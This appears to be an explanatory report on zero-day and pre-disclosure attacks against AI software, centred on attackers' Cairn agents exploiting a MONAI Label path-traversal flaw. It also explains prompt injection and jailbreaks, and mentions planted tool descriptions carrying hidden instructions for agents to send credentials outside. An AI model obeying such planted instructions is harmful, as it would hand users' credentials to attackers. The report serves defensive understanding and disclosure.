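# Attacks on unpublished flaws in AI software: how they happen, how they can be noticed early, and how they can be contained

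## What a zero-day is and where AI software can have one

A zero-day flaw is a software flaw for which no fix was available when attackers first used it. The name means that the software's maker had zero days to fix the flaw before the attacks began. Attackers have long used such flaws in operating systems, browsers and office programs, and AI software has them too. AI software includes everything that runs a deployed AI system: the model, the server that runs it, the agent framework that lets it plan steps and call tools, and the plugins and services connected to it. On 23 November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026).

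Defenders normally learn about a flaw from a published notice, then check whether they run the affected version, install the patch and search their logs for signs of the attack. When attackers use an unpublished flaw, defenders don't have the notice they need to start any of these steps.

### Flaws, exploits and the public record

The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly known flaws, gives each one a standard identifier, such as CVE-2026-9198. Each identifier has a public entry, called a CVE record, that names the affected product and the type of weakness. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability, or flaw, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is a working method for using a flaw, often a short piece of code. An advisory is a notice from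 a maker or researcher that describes the flaw and what users should do about it.

A flaw can have a CVE record even if no fix exists. The CVE program authorises organisations, many of them software makers, to issue identifiers, and its rules direct them to do so whether or not a fix is available. The record can also appear after the flaw is public, because an issuer has up to 72 hours after publicly disclosing an identifier to publish the record, and an advisory may have appeared well before anyone requested an identifier. Public disclosure is therefore best dated from the earliest advisory, CVE record or technical description.

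The security firm VulnCheck calculated that 28.96% of the exploited flaws it identified in 2025 were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, which it defined as the day the CVE record was published. That figure includes some flaws that were already public when the attacks began. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws had appeared in public advisories before they were attacked and received a CVE record only afterwards.

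A repair to open-source software can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can read the changed code and work out what was wrong with the old version. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examines Java packages in the Maven ecosystem, reports that a fix openly labelled as a security fix usually makes the flaw public before the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists it. For 106 flaws, however, the NVD entry came out before the repaired release, and projects that depended on the package waited weeks to months for a fix to install. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the firm VulnCheck treats any published patch as a public disclosure, whether or not it is labelled as a security fix.

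A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a flaw for which there is evidence of real attacks. CISA and VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of them. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update or the removal of the product, to enter the agency's catalogue. An attempted attack on a honeypot (a decoy system with no real users) counts as exploitation, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration does not. US federal agencies must act on listed flaws, and under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, they have as little as three days for the most dangerous ones, CyberScoop reported. The catalogue cannot warn of unpublished flaws, because a flaw without an identifier cannot enter it.

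### Six events in the life of a flaw

Much of the confusion over "zero-day" comes from people having different pairs of events in mind. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, researchers at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, built a model that makes the pairs explicit. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, use it to judge how well disclosure works. It has six events:

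- the maker learns of the flaw;
- a fix is ready;
- users have installed the fix;
- the public learns of the flaw;
- an exploit is public, in enough detail for others to repeat it;
- someone observes attacks that use the flaw.

Some orders are impossible because a maker cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and nobody can install a fix that does not exist. The model also assumes that the maker learns of a flaw as soon as the public does, and that the public learns of it as soon as an exploit is published. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists the 70 orders that remain. The best order is the one in the list above, and the worst starts with attacks and ends with the fix reaching users.

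Four of the six events are enough to show what makes an attack pre-disclosure:

> maker learns → fix ready → public learns → attacks seen

> attacks seen → maker learns → fix ready → public learns

A pre-disclosure attack begins before the public learns of the flaw. Attacks that begin after the announcement affect users who have not updated.

A flaw is a zero-day if attacks on it begin before a fix is available. The second order above meets both this test and the pre-disclosure test, but some cases meet only one. If a researcher publishes a flaw and attackers exploit it the next day, before the maker has fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day but the attack is not pre-disclosure. If a maker fixes a flaw in a routine update without mentioning it, attackers can compare the two versions and attack users who haven't updated. Those attacks are pre-disclosure because no advisory has appeared, but the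 flaw is not a zero-day because a fix was available. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* records three common meanings of "zero-day attack": an attack before the maker knows about the flaw, before a fix is available, or before the public knows. Two analysts can therefore agree that a case is a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things by it.

CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often attacks would come first if nobody had any skill, assuming that at each stage every possible next event is equally likely. Attacks then precede public knowledge of the flaw in one third of cases and precede the fix in 62.5%. These figures are a baseline for judging real outcomes, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

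The sixth event is the *observation* of attacks. An attack can run for months before anyone notices it, but the model excludes this period because outsiders can rarely date it. For the same reason, CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates public exploits from observed attacks and assumes no causal link between them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public exploit code as a measure of the supply of attack technology and exploitation as a measure of its use. Many flaws with public exploit code are never used in an attack, and many attackers use code they never publish.

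Even the observable dates are scarce. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them but found a dated fix for only 15.7%. The records never showed when the maker first heard of the flaw. Most of the "exploitation" dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a backlog. So for the great majority of exploited flaws, open records cannot show whether the attack or the fix came first.

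### The layers of a deployed assistant

A company might set up an AI assistant that answers its staff's questions, searches internal documents and drafts emails. Employees see a single chat window, but the assistant is made up of several pieces of software from different makers.

The model is the central part of AI software, a large file of numbers that turns input text into output text. Its characteristic weakness is that attackers can steer it with their wording, which lets them do whatever the assistant has permission to do, such as reading mail or querying a database. Only someone who can retrain the model, usually its developer, can change how it responds. A company that downloaded the model must then install the new version itself, while one that uses it over the internet gets whichever version the provider runs. A model file can also carry hidden code that runs when a program opens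 it, but that should be fixed in the program.

The model server loads the model and answers requests over a network. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes several flaws at this layer. One in Ollama, a widely used server for running models on one's own machines, let attackers reach files outside the intended folder. Attackers could use it to gain full administrator control remotely, because Ollama's documented set-up for several users opens the server to the whole network. Vulnerable versions of vLLM, another server, turned incoming data back into live program objects, which can let an attacker's code run. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to model providers, had a flaw that made it forward a request with the company's own access key attached. In each case the project's maintainers write the fix, and every organisation that runs its own copy has to install it.

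People can also disagree about whether a weakness is a flaw. Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines, has a control panel with no login. Its makers document this and expect the operator to supply a firewall. Attackers exploited exposed Ray clusters in a campaign that the security firm Oligo named ShadowRay. Under the CVE rules, an issuer should treat an insecure default setting as a flaw, but may decline if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. An operator who relies only on CVE records could miss this kind of danger.

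The agent framework sits above the server and decides which tool the model calls next. Frameworks often run code in normal use, which makes a missing check dangerous. Langflow, a program for building AI agents, had a flaw (CVE-2026-9198) that let anyone who could reach a default installation take full control of it without logging in. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 1.10.1 in July 2026, and CISA listed it as exploited on 5 August, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). Operators had to install the new version themselves. No details of the attacks were public when CISA listed the flaw, so these dates do not show whether it was a zero-day.

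Tool connectors link the model to files, databases and outside services, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A connector needs passwords or keys for whatever it reaches, and an attacker who controls it can take them. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a LiteLLM feature for testing MCP connections that, in a vulnerable version, would start a program the attacker chose on the server. Whoever maintains the connector, or the software that launches it, has to supply the fix. A company with a dozen connectors may have to follow a dozen maintainers, and must install each update separately.

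The company could instead rent the whole assistant as a hosted service. The provider is then both the maker and the installer, and CERT/CC points out that it can deploy a fix once it is ready, without the public hearing of the flaw. Microsoft was able to repair EchoLeak, a flaw in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, on its own servers. Customers have nothing to install, but they can't speed up the repair and may never learn that they were exposed. The CVE rules forbid issuers from rejecting a flaw just because it is in a cloud service or an AI product, and recommend disclosure when the flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the provider need to act. A provider that has already fixed the flaw itself can often argue that neither condition holds.

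### Code flaws and model-level flaws

The flaws in Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and Langflow are ordinary code flaws, in which a programmer left out a check or trusted data from outside. A programmer can fix them the same way as in software that doesn't serve a language model. After the patch, the same attack fails every time.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A conventional program can keep its instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model takes in the developer's rules, the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably determines which instructions the model should follow. A jailbreak exploits a related weakness. The user words a request so that the model produces what its developer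 trained it to refuse. Developers use further training and filters to lower the share of attempts that succeed, but there is no faulty line of code to replace, and a reworded attack may still get through.

The CVE system reflects this unevenly. Under its rules, getting around a defence that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a flaw, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault in its implementation. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, but many of them seem to fall under it. Prompt injection, however, has an official weakness class. By November 2026, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page for that class kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 flaws. The collection that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used held 418,263 CVE records at about the same time. The first count is probably too low, since issuers can file a prompt-injection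 flaw under an older class, but the gap is still enormous.

The 29 exceptions include a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Its record, which CIRCL reproduces, lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw, as a record for a code flaw would. GitLab could issue a fix because it controlled the application around the model, and so controlled what text reached the model and what happened to its output. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, one of the program's working groups stressed, while drafting guidance on AI products, that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

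"Zero-day" has a clear meaning for a prompt-injection flaw in a particular application, because the application has a maker and a fixed version, and one can check whether attackers used the flaw before the fix. For a new jailbreak or injection technique, the term can mean only that attackers used the technique before the model's developer, or the public, knew of it. That may well be true, and investigators could confirm it with good logs. But the term can't distinguish attacks that came before the fix from later ones if no complete fix ever arrives. CERT/CC's term "forever day", for a flaw that people expect to stay unpatched indefinitely, is closer, although its examples are abandoned products and owners who never install updates. A count of "AI zero-days" that includes both jailbreaks and flaws like Langflow's therefore combines two different things.

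### How long attacks ran in ordinary software

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), the classic measurement of attacks made before a flaw is disclosed, predates all of this software. It studied programs for Microsoft Windows, using data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from customers' computers between 2008 and early 2012.

The researchers worked backwards from flaws that were already public. They found the antivirus signatures for malicious files that exploited those flaws, then got the files' digital fingerprints from records of 225 million virus detections on 9 million computers. They searched for the same fingerprints in a separate log of programs that customers had downloaded, which covered about 300 million files, both harmless and malicious, on 11 million computers. The log had recorded the malicious files before anyone knew what they were. If a file appeared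 in the log before its flaw was public, that pointed to a pre-disclosure attack.

They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously reported as attacked before disclosure. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before the flaw became public, with an average of 312 days and a median of about eight months. For each of 15 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which fits careful use against chosen targets. Public exploit databases held release dates for only four of the exploits, all within a day of disclosure, although working exploits for those four flaws had already circulated for 8 to 30 months.

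After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras attributed the growth largely to other criminals reusing exploits that had already worked. These figures call for caution because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. Antivirus firms also write signatures once a flaw is known, so attacks become easier to detect just as they may be becoming more common. The increase is credible, but the largest multiples are much less certain.

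The durations are minimums because the download log began in February 2008, and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, including some that attackers exploited through websites and some whose exploit files changed form with each copy. A break-in at an exposed Langflow or Ollama server comes over the network and may not leave any file of the kind Symantec logged. The 312-day figure therefore applies to Windows malware of that period and can't be used as an estimate for AI software.

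Newer figures do not show that the period has shrunk either. In their 2026 data, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 69 flaws with exploitation recorded before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days. But most of their exploitation dates are the days when a catalogue listed the flaw. Those dates reflect when someone reported exploitation, and the attacks may have begun long before. Bilge and Dumitras, by contrast, could search old download logs for the first trace of an attack.

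## How attackers used an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, and why AI software attracts them

MONAI Label is an open-source server that runs AI models to help radiologists and researchers mark up CT, MRI and pathology images. In September 2026 attackers broke into a university's copy through an unpublished flaw. Investigators can rarely say when such an attack began, but here they had the attackers' own records.

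Amazon's threat intelligence team found those records on 10 September, on a server the attackers had left open to the internet without a login. The server ran Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents to get from a starting point to a goal, both described in plain language. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon could read the operator's prompts and the history of the agents' actions. The company worked with a government partner to warn the universities, which it has not named.

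### A day of failure and 11 minutes of success

The campaign began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). The operator gave the agents a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose the methods themselves.

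Most of what the agents tried failed. They spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's server running Redis, a database that keeps its contents in memory, but could not take it over even though it accepted connections without a login. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* describes attempts to load their own code, to escape the restricted environment in which Redis runs scripts, and to corrupt its memory. They got a little further with Qdrant, a database often used with language models, on the same machine. A flaw in Qdrant let them map the internal network, but they could not guess the passwords of the services they found on it.

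The agents also failed to break into another university's server, which had graphics processors for AI work. They collected about 80 real usernames from faculty directories, lab websites and research papers, then tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours, but none worked.

A third target ran MONAI Label. The agents mapped its interface, found a file upload feature, and confirmed by testing that they could make it save a file outside its proper folder. They wrote the first files to the server about 11 minutes after they began mapping.

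The attackers gained control of the machine in a later session, not during those 11 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The agents used the same flaw to plant a file that the server would run the next time it started a new process. They then started a model-training job, a normal function of the program, and the new process ran the file and connected back to the attackers with root privileges, meaning full control of the machine.

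In one session, the operator directed the agents more closely, giving them a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software, and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attackers had opened this route with the same flaw but has not confirmed it. Some press accounts nevertheless report the second break-in as fact.

### An unchecked file path

Programmers call this class of flaw path traversal. A server that accepts uploads should keep them in one folder. MONAI Label joined the name that the sender supplied to the folder's location and saved the file at the resulting location, so a sender could choose a name that led out of the folder. The server could write only where its own account had permission, so the harm depended on how the operator had set up the server. On the university's machine, the account evidently had every permission.

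MONAI Label ships with its login switched off, so anyone who could reach the server could exploit the flaw. Switching the login on helped only in part, because an ordinary annotator's account was enough to carry out the attack, as Jack (2026) notes in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968*, a post for the security firm Suriq. The project's maintainers warn in their documentation that the server is not meant to be exposed to the internet. But research groups often start such a server with a single command on a workstation or a rented cloud machine, and the central IT department may not know that it needs updating.

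The flaw is an old and simple kind, and the agents found it by trying a standard test on an obvious field. That they took only 11 minutes suggests hardly anyone had examined MONAI Label. Their 16 hours on the Redis server are a better guide to what they could do to software that experts have attacked and repaired for years.

### From discovery to a fixed release

The CVE record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026), dates the start of exploitation to September 2026 and rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes that CISA lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) reports that the advisory and the first fixed release came four days apart.

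| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The attackers begin their campaign | Constantin |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attackers' Cairn server | Greig |
| 19 October | The maintainers merge a fix into the public source code | The Hacker News |
| 18 November | The maintainers publish an advisory | Mynavi News |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its report and the CVE record appears | Intruder |
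| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which contains the fix | Mynavi News |
| 23 November | CISA lists the flaw, with a deadline of 26 November for US federal civilian agencies | Networks Asia |
| 25 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.8, which closes two more critical flaws | Jack |

Amazon told the maintainers about the flaw, and they then fixed it. Press accounts of Amazon's report do not include the date of that message, but Amazon presumably sent it between 10 September and 19 October.

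The fix was then public in the source code, where attackers could study it, for 30 days before the advisory and 34 days before the release. Operators had no notice to take their servers off the network until the advisory, and until the release they could get a fixed version only by building it from the source code. Amazon's account covers only the September attacks, so it does not show whether other attackers exploited the flaw during those weeks.

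The disclosure date would be 19 October under VulnCheck's disclosure policy, because the patch became readable then, or 20 November in a count based on CVE records. The attacks came before both dates and before any fix, so this was both a zero-day and a pre-disclosure attack.

Version 0.8.6 of MONAI Label fixed the flaw the attackers had used and a similar one in the way the server unpacked uploaded archives. Three days later, version 0.8.8 fixed the two critical flaws that Jack describes. Operators who stopped at 0.8.6 remained exposed to those two flaws.

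### How sure Amazon was

Amazon had high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day. It had found no fix, reported issue, advisory or earlier mention in vulnerability databases, and the maintainers later confirmed the flaw. This is good evidence that the flaw was unpublished and unfixed in September, but it doesn't prove that Cairn's agents were the first to find it. Version 0.8.5, the newest release at the time, dated from 2024, and someone else could have used the flaw unnoticed since then.

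The company was less sure who was responsible. It linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, because the prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the system's clock was on China Standard Time, and the targets would probably interest China. An attacker can fake a language or a clock setting. Amazon did not tie the campaign to a named group or show that a government was behind it.

### Other attacks with Cairn

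Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document Cairn in real attacks, by Help Net Security's count. Cairn's developer describes it as a general problem-solving engine, and it has no built-in plan for hacking. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security told Greig that this makes it less predictable than tools built for hacking.

Gambit had reported in September that criminals had used Cairn and two other open-source tools against online retailers. They broke into at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 records of payment cards that were still valid. In October the firm NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels open to the internet and traced them to three criminal groups. The largest group had run more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly on targets in the United States, Japan and Australia. About one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just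 under 23 hours on average.

In November, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a more political campaign, in which an attacker with suspected links to China ran 25 Cairn operations against organisations in semiconductors, defence and civil society. The attacker gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets, according to Zorz (2026) in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes*, a UA.News article relaying an Ars Technica report, adds that the agents stole personal data, created lasting administrator accounts and altered a voting document on industry standards.

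The successful break-ins that Unit 42 described relied mostly on weak passwords, login bypasses, and old published flaws. The MONAI Label attack is therefore unusual even among attacks by AI agents, and most of Cairn's victims could have protected themselves with ordinary updates and better passwords. The sample is also skewed toward careless attackers. Amazon and NorForge both learned of these attacks from control panels without a login, and Gambit based its account on a server that the attacker used to stage the campaign. Careful attackers, who may also be the most likely to hold unpublished flaws, would not be found this way.

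### What an attacker gets from an AI server

The passwords and keys that an assistant's tool connectors need are often stored together on one server. Attackers targeted these after Langflow's developers disclosed an earlier flaw in March 2026. The cloud security firm Sysdig saw the first attempts within 20 hours of the advisory, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Nobody had published exploit code, so the attackers worked from the advisory's description. They stole keys and credentials that gave access to connected databases.

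Those attacks followed disclosure, but they show what the attackers wanted. Stolen keys also explain why attackers would want to strike before a flaw is disclosed. A patch fixes the flaw in Langflow, but a stolen database password works until someone changes it, so an attacker who gets in a week before the advisory can still use that password after every operator has updated.

LiteLLM, the gateway that passes requests on to model providers, concentrates keys in the same way. The security firm Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. In March 2026 attackers got tampered copies into the public package index that developers install it from, probably through an earlier break-in at the makers of Trivy, a security scanner. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a decoy LiteLLM server, and three separate sources sent it a program written to collect cloud credentials.

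The machines themselves attract attackers because they contain the expensive processors that AI work needs. An intruder on one model server may be able to run code on the rest of the cluster, copy the company's models or mine cryptocurrency at its expense.

AI software also makes it easier to turn a small flaw into full control. In many programs, an attacker who exploits a flaw to save a file must still find a way to run it. MONAI Label starts new processes whenever a user trains a model, and the agents used that function to run their file. Agent frameworks such as Langflow make this even easier because they run code in normal use. A monitoring program will therefore have trouble telling an attack from normal work just by detecting that new code is running.

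### Servers without a login

This matters more because attackers can reach the servers. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a study of 320,102 language-model services, running on 15 frameworks, that anyone could contact over the internet. In that study, many services required no login and many did not encrypt their traffic. The services without a login were concentrated on the same well-known ports (the numbered channels on which each program listens by default), which automated scanners routinely check.

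The 320,102 servers were all reachable, but Hammouchi and Lenzini do not say what share lacked a login. Some open services may be deliberate public demonstrations with nothing of value behind them. The study also covers only what scanners can see from outside, so it provides little information about servers on internal networks, which an intruder already inside the network can often reach. Still, a commercial scan of about a million exposed AI services is consistent with the study's findings.

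Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this to a common design assumption rather than to carelessness. Developers of model servers commonly assume that only trusted people can reach the network, and leave the operator to ensure this. Ollama's multi-user set-up, Ray's control panel and MONAI Label all work this way. The arrangement suits a researcher working alone on one machine, but it fails when they move the program to a cloud server so that colleagues can use it, because nothing forces them to add the missing protection.

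Scanners list a new AI service within hours of its going online, and anyone who queries the service can typically see its version and model names. An attacker who knows of an unpublished flaw in one framework can therefore compile a list of targets before the first attack.

### Copied code and slow releases

Developers of AI software build quickly and borrow code from each other, including its mistakes. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a case traced by Avi Lumelsky of the security firm Oligo. Meta's framework for its Llama models turned data from the network back into program objects without checking it, a flaw Meta fixed in October 2024. Lumelsky then found nearly identical code in five other model servers, including ones from Nvidia and Microsoft. In at least a few cases, the developers had copied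 it. More than a year after Meta's fix, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had no patch and another server, SGLang, had only an incomplete one.

Anyone who read Meta's fix closely could thus learn what to look for in the other servers, whose makers had announced nothing at the time. A fix can also point to a similar flaw in the same program. The researcher Aviral Srivastava found the Langflow flaw of March 2026 by studying how the developers had repaired an older one and noticing that they had left the same kind of weakness in another part of the interface. He reported it, but an attacker who studied the same repair could have found the flaw and kept it secret.

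Unlike the teams behind the fast-moving projects, MONAI Label's maintainers had issued no release since 2024, and the fix went unreleased for more than a month after it was finished. A small team may explain the delay, though that is a guess. Projects with few maintainers often have nobody assigned to look for flaws in the code or prepare urgent releases, even though hospitals and universities use their software.

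### Why agents make obscure programs worth searching

For a long time, obscurity gave such programs some protection. Few people could find a new flaw and build a working exploit, and they had more valuable targets than a program with few users. In NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt expected AI to bring more zero-day attacks by making these skills less scarce. He was commenting on an early test in which AI systems searched 188 open-source projects and found 15 previously unknown flaws.

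The MONAI Label attack supports his view. The operator named some universities, and the agents examined whatever was running there, so nobody had to decide that a medical annotation tool was worth an expert's time. When the agents failed on one machine, they lost some computing time and moved to the next.

Another campaign shows the same habit with published flaws. Unit 42 described an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who used the DeepSeek model through an agent framework called Hermes and went after more than 460 targets with a mix of automated and manual methods. When restrictive settings on a target blocked the agent's attack through a known Langflow flaw, the agent looked up other flaws on its own, including some in the automation program n8n. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 estimated that the agent took minutes to do target analysis that would take a person hundreds of hours.

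Flaws become easier for defenders to find too, and a maintainer could have run the same test on MONAI Label's upload feature. But an attacker needs only one neglected program on a network, so protecting the network requires someone to check them all.

### Keeping a flaw secret or using it at once

Each time attackers use an unpublished flaw, they risk someone noticing, and once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw stops working against anyone who installs it. Spies who want to stay inside a few chosen networks therefore have good reason to use such a flaw sparingly. The Windows flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied fit this pattern, since attacks on most of them reached very few computers and went on for months. But a well-equipped group does not always hold back. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes one that had custom malware and several undisclosed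 flaws. Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems with no value to a spy, recorded attempts to use a flaw in Citrix products before it was public. Those attempts suggest that the attackers were not choosing their targets with much care.

Extortionists, by contrast, are unlikely to keep a flaw secret for long, because a victim who receives a ransom demand knows about the break-in and will try to find out how it happened. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, made this case in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). He said criminals have a harder time using a zero-day for long, so they do best to use it quickly, often against many targets at once. The group Google had uncovered was planning an attack of this kind.

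The attackers in the MONAI Label case do not seem to have considered saving the flaw for later. Their agents had orders to get into a server, found a flaw on the way and used it within minutes. If flaws in AI software are this easy to find, saving one makes less sense, because a rival may find it too and prompt a fix, and because the attacker can probably find another. That reasoning applies to neglected programs with simple flaws, but a flaw that takes months of expert work to find in a well-defended product is still worth hiding.

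## Three views on what defenders should do first

The security firms that investigated attacks with Cairn gave defenders different advice. According to Help Net Security, Unit 42 recommended better account protection, fewer systems exposed to the internet and regular patching, because the attacks it documented mostly used known weaknesses. Amazon put detection first and wanted the most reliable alarms to trigger an automatic response. Gambit argued that fast patching is no longer enough. It advised organisations to identify the systems their revenue depends on and prove they can restore them while under attack.

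The disagreement extends well beyond Cairn. Some people would spend the next hour or dollar on finding and fixing flaws, others on watching for attacks, and others on limiting what a successful attacker can do. Hardly anyone thinks one of these is enough, but people disagree about which should come first when an organisation lacks the time or money to do all three well.

### Finding and fixing flaws first

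If a developer fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, nobody has to detect an attack or repair the damage. The fix also protects every user who installs it, whereas each operator has to set up its own monitoring and permissions.

Searching for flaws used to be slow, and automated tools missed many of them. Software makers have long relied on fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. An AI model can instead analyze the code and detect how distant parts interact. According to TechRepublic's *AI Beats Hackers to a Zero-Day Cybersecurity Discovery, Twice*, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that two decades of testing had missed. SQLite's maintainers confirmed that only attackers had known of it. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said he believed this was the first time an AI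 agent had helped to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

Anthropic treats AI's ability to find flaws as a reason for urgency. When it announced Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI and reporting them to makers, it warned that attackers could use such searches to hijack systems, disrupt operations or steal data. If attackers will soon be able to search any program this way, makers have good reason to search their own programs first. This reasoning depends on both sides finding largely the same flaws. If they don't, defenders can fix a great many flaws and still leave attackers with almost as many to exploit.

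Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, makes a similar recommendation with much less alarm. He argues that giving defenders the more advanced models will probably do more to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the makers do. Attackers had exploited flaws found with AI about as rarely as other flaws, so he sees the growing number of discoveries mainly as a chance to make repairs in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* points out that this counts against the "vulnpocalypse" some people fear, in which a flood of new flaws comes under mass attack. Garrity also thinks AI discovery has been overhyped, and he criticises Anthropic because few of the findings it announced have led to CVE records.

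His comparison covers only reported flaws. It leaves out any flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret, so the low rate of exploitation is weak evidence about which side finds flaws first. Attackers are certainly trying to find flaws with AI. The Next Web reported that the criminals' exploit Google uncovered in 2026, probably built with AI, used a mistake in a program's high-level design rather than a memory error or an unchecked input. Fuzzing seldom reveals design mistakes like this, so AI may be helping both attackers and defenders find flaws that were previously hard to detect.

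### Watching for attacks first

Software makers will miss some flaws no matter how well they search. People whose first priority is watching for attacks point out that attackers have to prepare, and that they send traffic to other people's machines when they do.

GreyNoise, a firm that records malicious traffic with sensors around the world, studied surges of scanning, password guessing and exploit attempts against particular products. The disclosure of a new flaw in the same technology usually followed within six weeks. GreyNoise suggests that some attackers may already have an exploit and be listing the machines it will work on, while others may discover the flaw while probing. In both cases, defenders can act without knowing what the flaw is. Blocking the addresses behind the surge may keep an organisation off the attackers' list, and a security chief can cite the surge as a reason to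 tighten settings or ask for more staff.

GreyNoise found this pattern only in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls and remote-access tools. It has also seen attackers scouting AI software, but that doesn't show that disclosures follow in the same way. Around Christmas 2025, two IP addresses sent tens of thousands of requests to exposed AI services, including a decoy GreyNoise set up. The requests contained trivial questions, such as how many states the United States has, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Such questions could, without setting off an alarm, reveal which model was running.

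Attackers may also test prompt injection where defenders can see it. In August 2026, someone tried to load false tool descriptions onto one of Amazon's decoy tool connectors. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for AI agents to send credentials to an outside server. The visitor never registered the descriptions, and no agent read them. Amazon thinks this was probably a test, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026).

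Amazon has built much of its defence on such decoys. CJ Moses, its chief information security officer, says the measure that matters is "mean time to defence", which has to be minutes or even seconds. In Computer Weekly's *How AWS is protecting customers from cyber threats*, he says the decoy network, MadPot, sends what it records to a system that automatically blocks the threats Amazon is surest about. Amazon can therefore use an attack on one decoy to protect every customer. Eric Brandwine, a senior Amazon engineer, told Computertrends that even the faintest signal will show up somewhere on the company's network. Few other organisations could say that, and a university with a handful of servers depends on what companies like Amazon choose to share.

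The decoys have caught attacks on unpublished flaws, including the Citrix flaw that AWS described. Moses reports that in October 2026 they recorded an attempt to use an exploit called PHP2Shell, four days before the two flaws behind it were publicly disclosed. The flaws were still under embargo, an agreement among those who knew of them not to publish before a set date. With four days' warning, an operator could take a server off the network or put it behind a firewall, but only if someone recognises the recorded attack in time.

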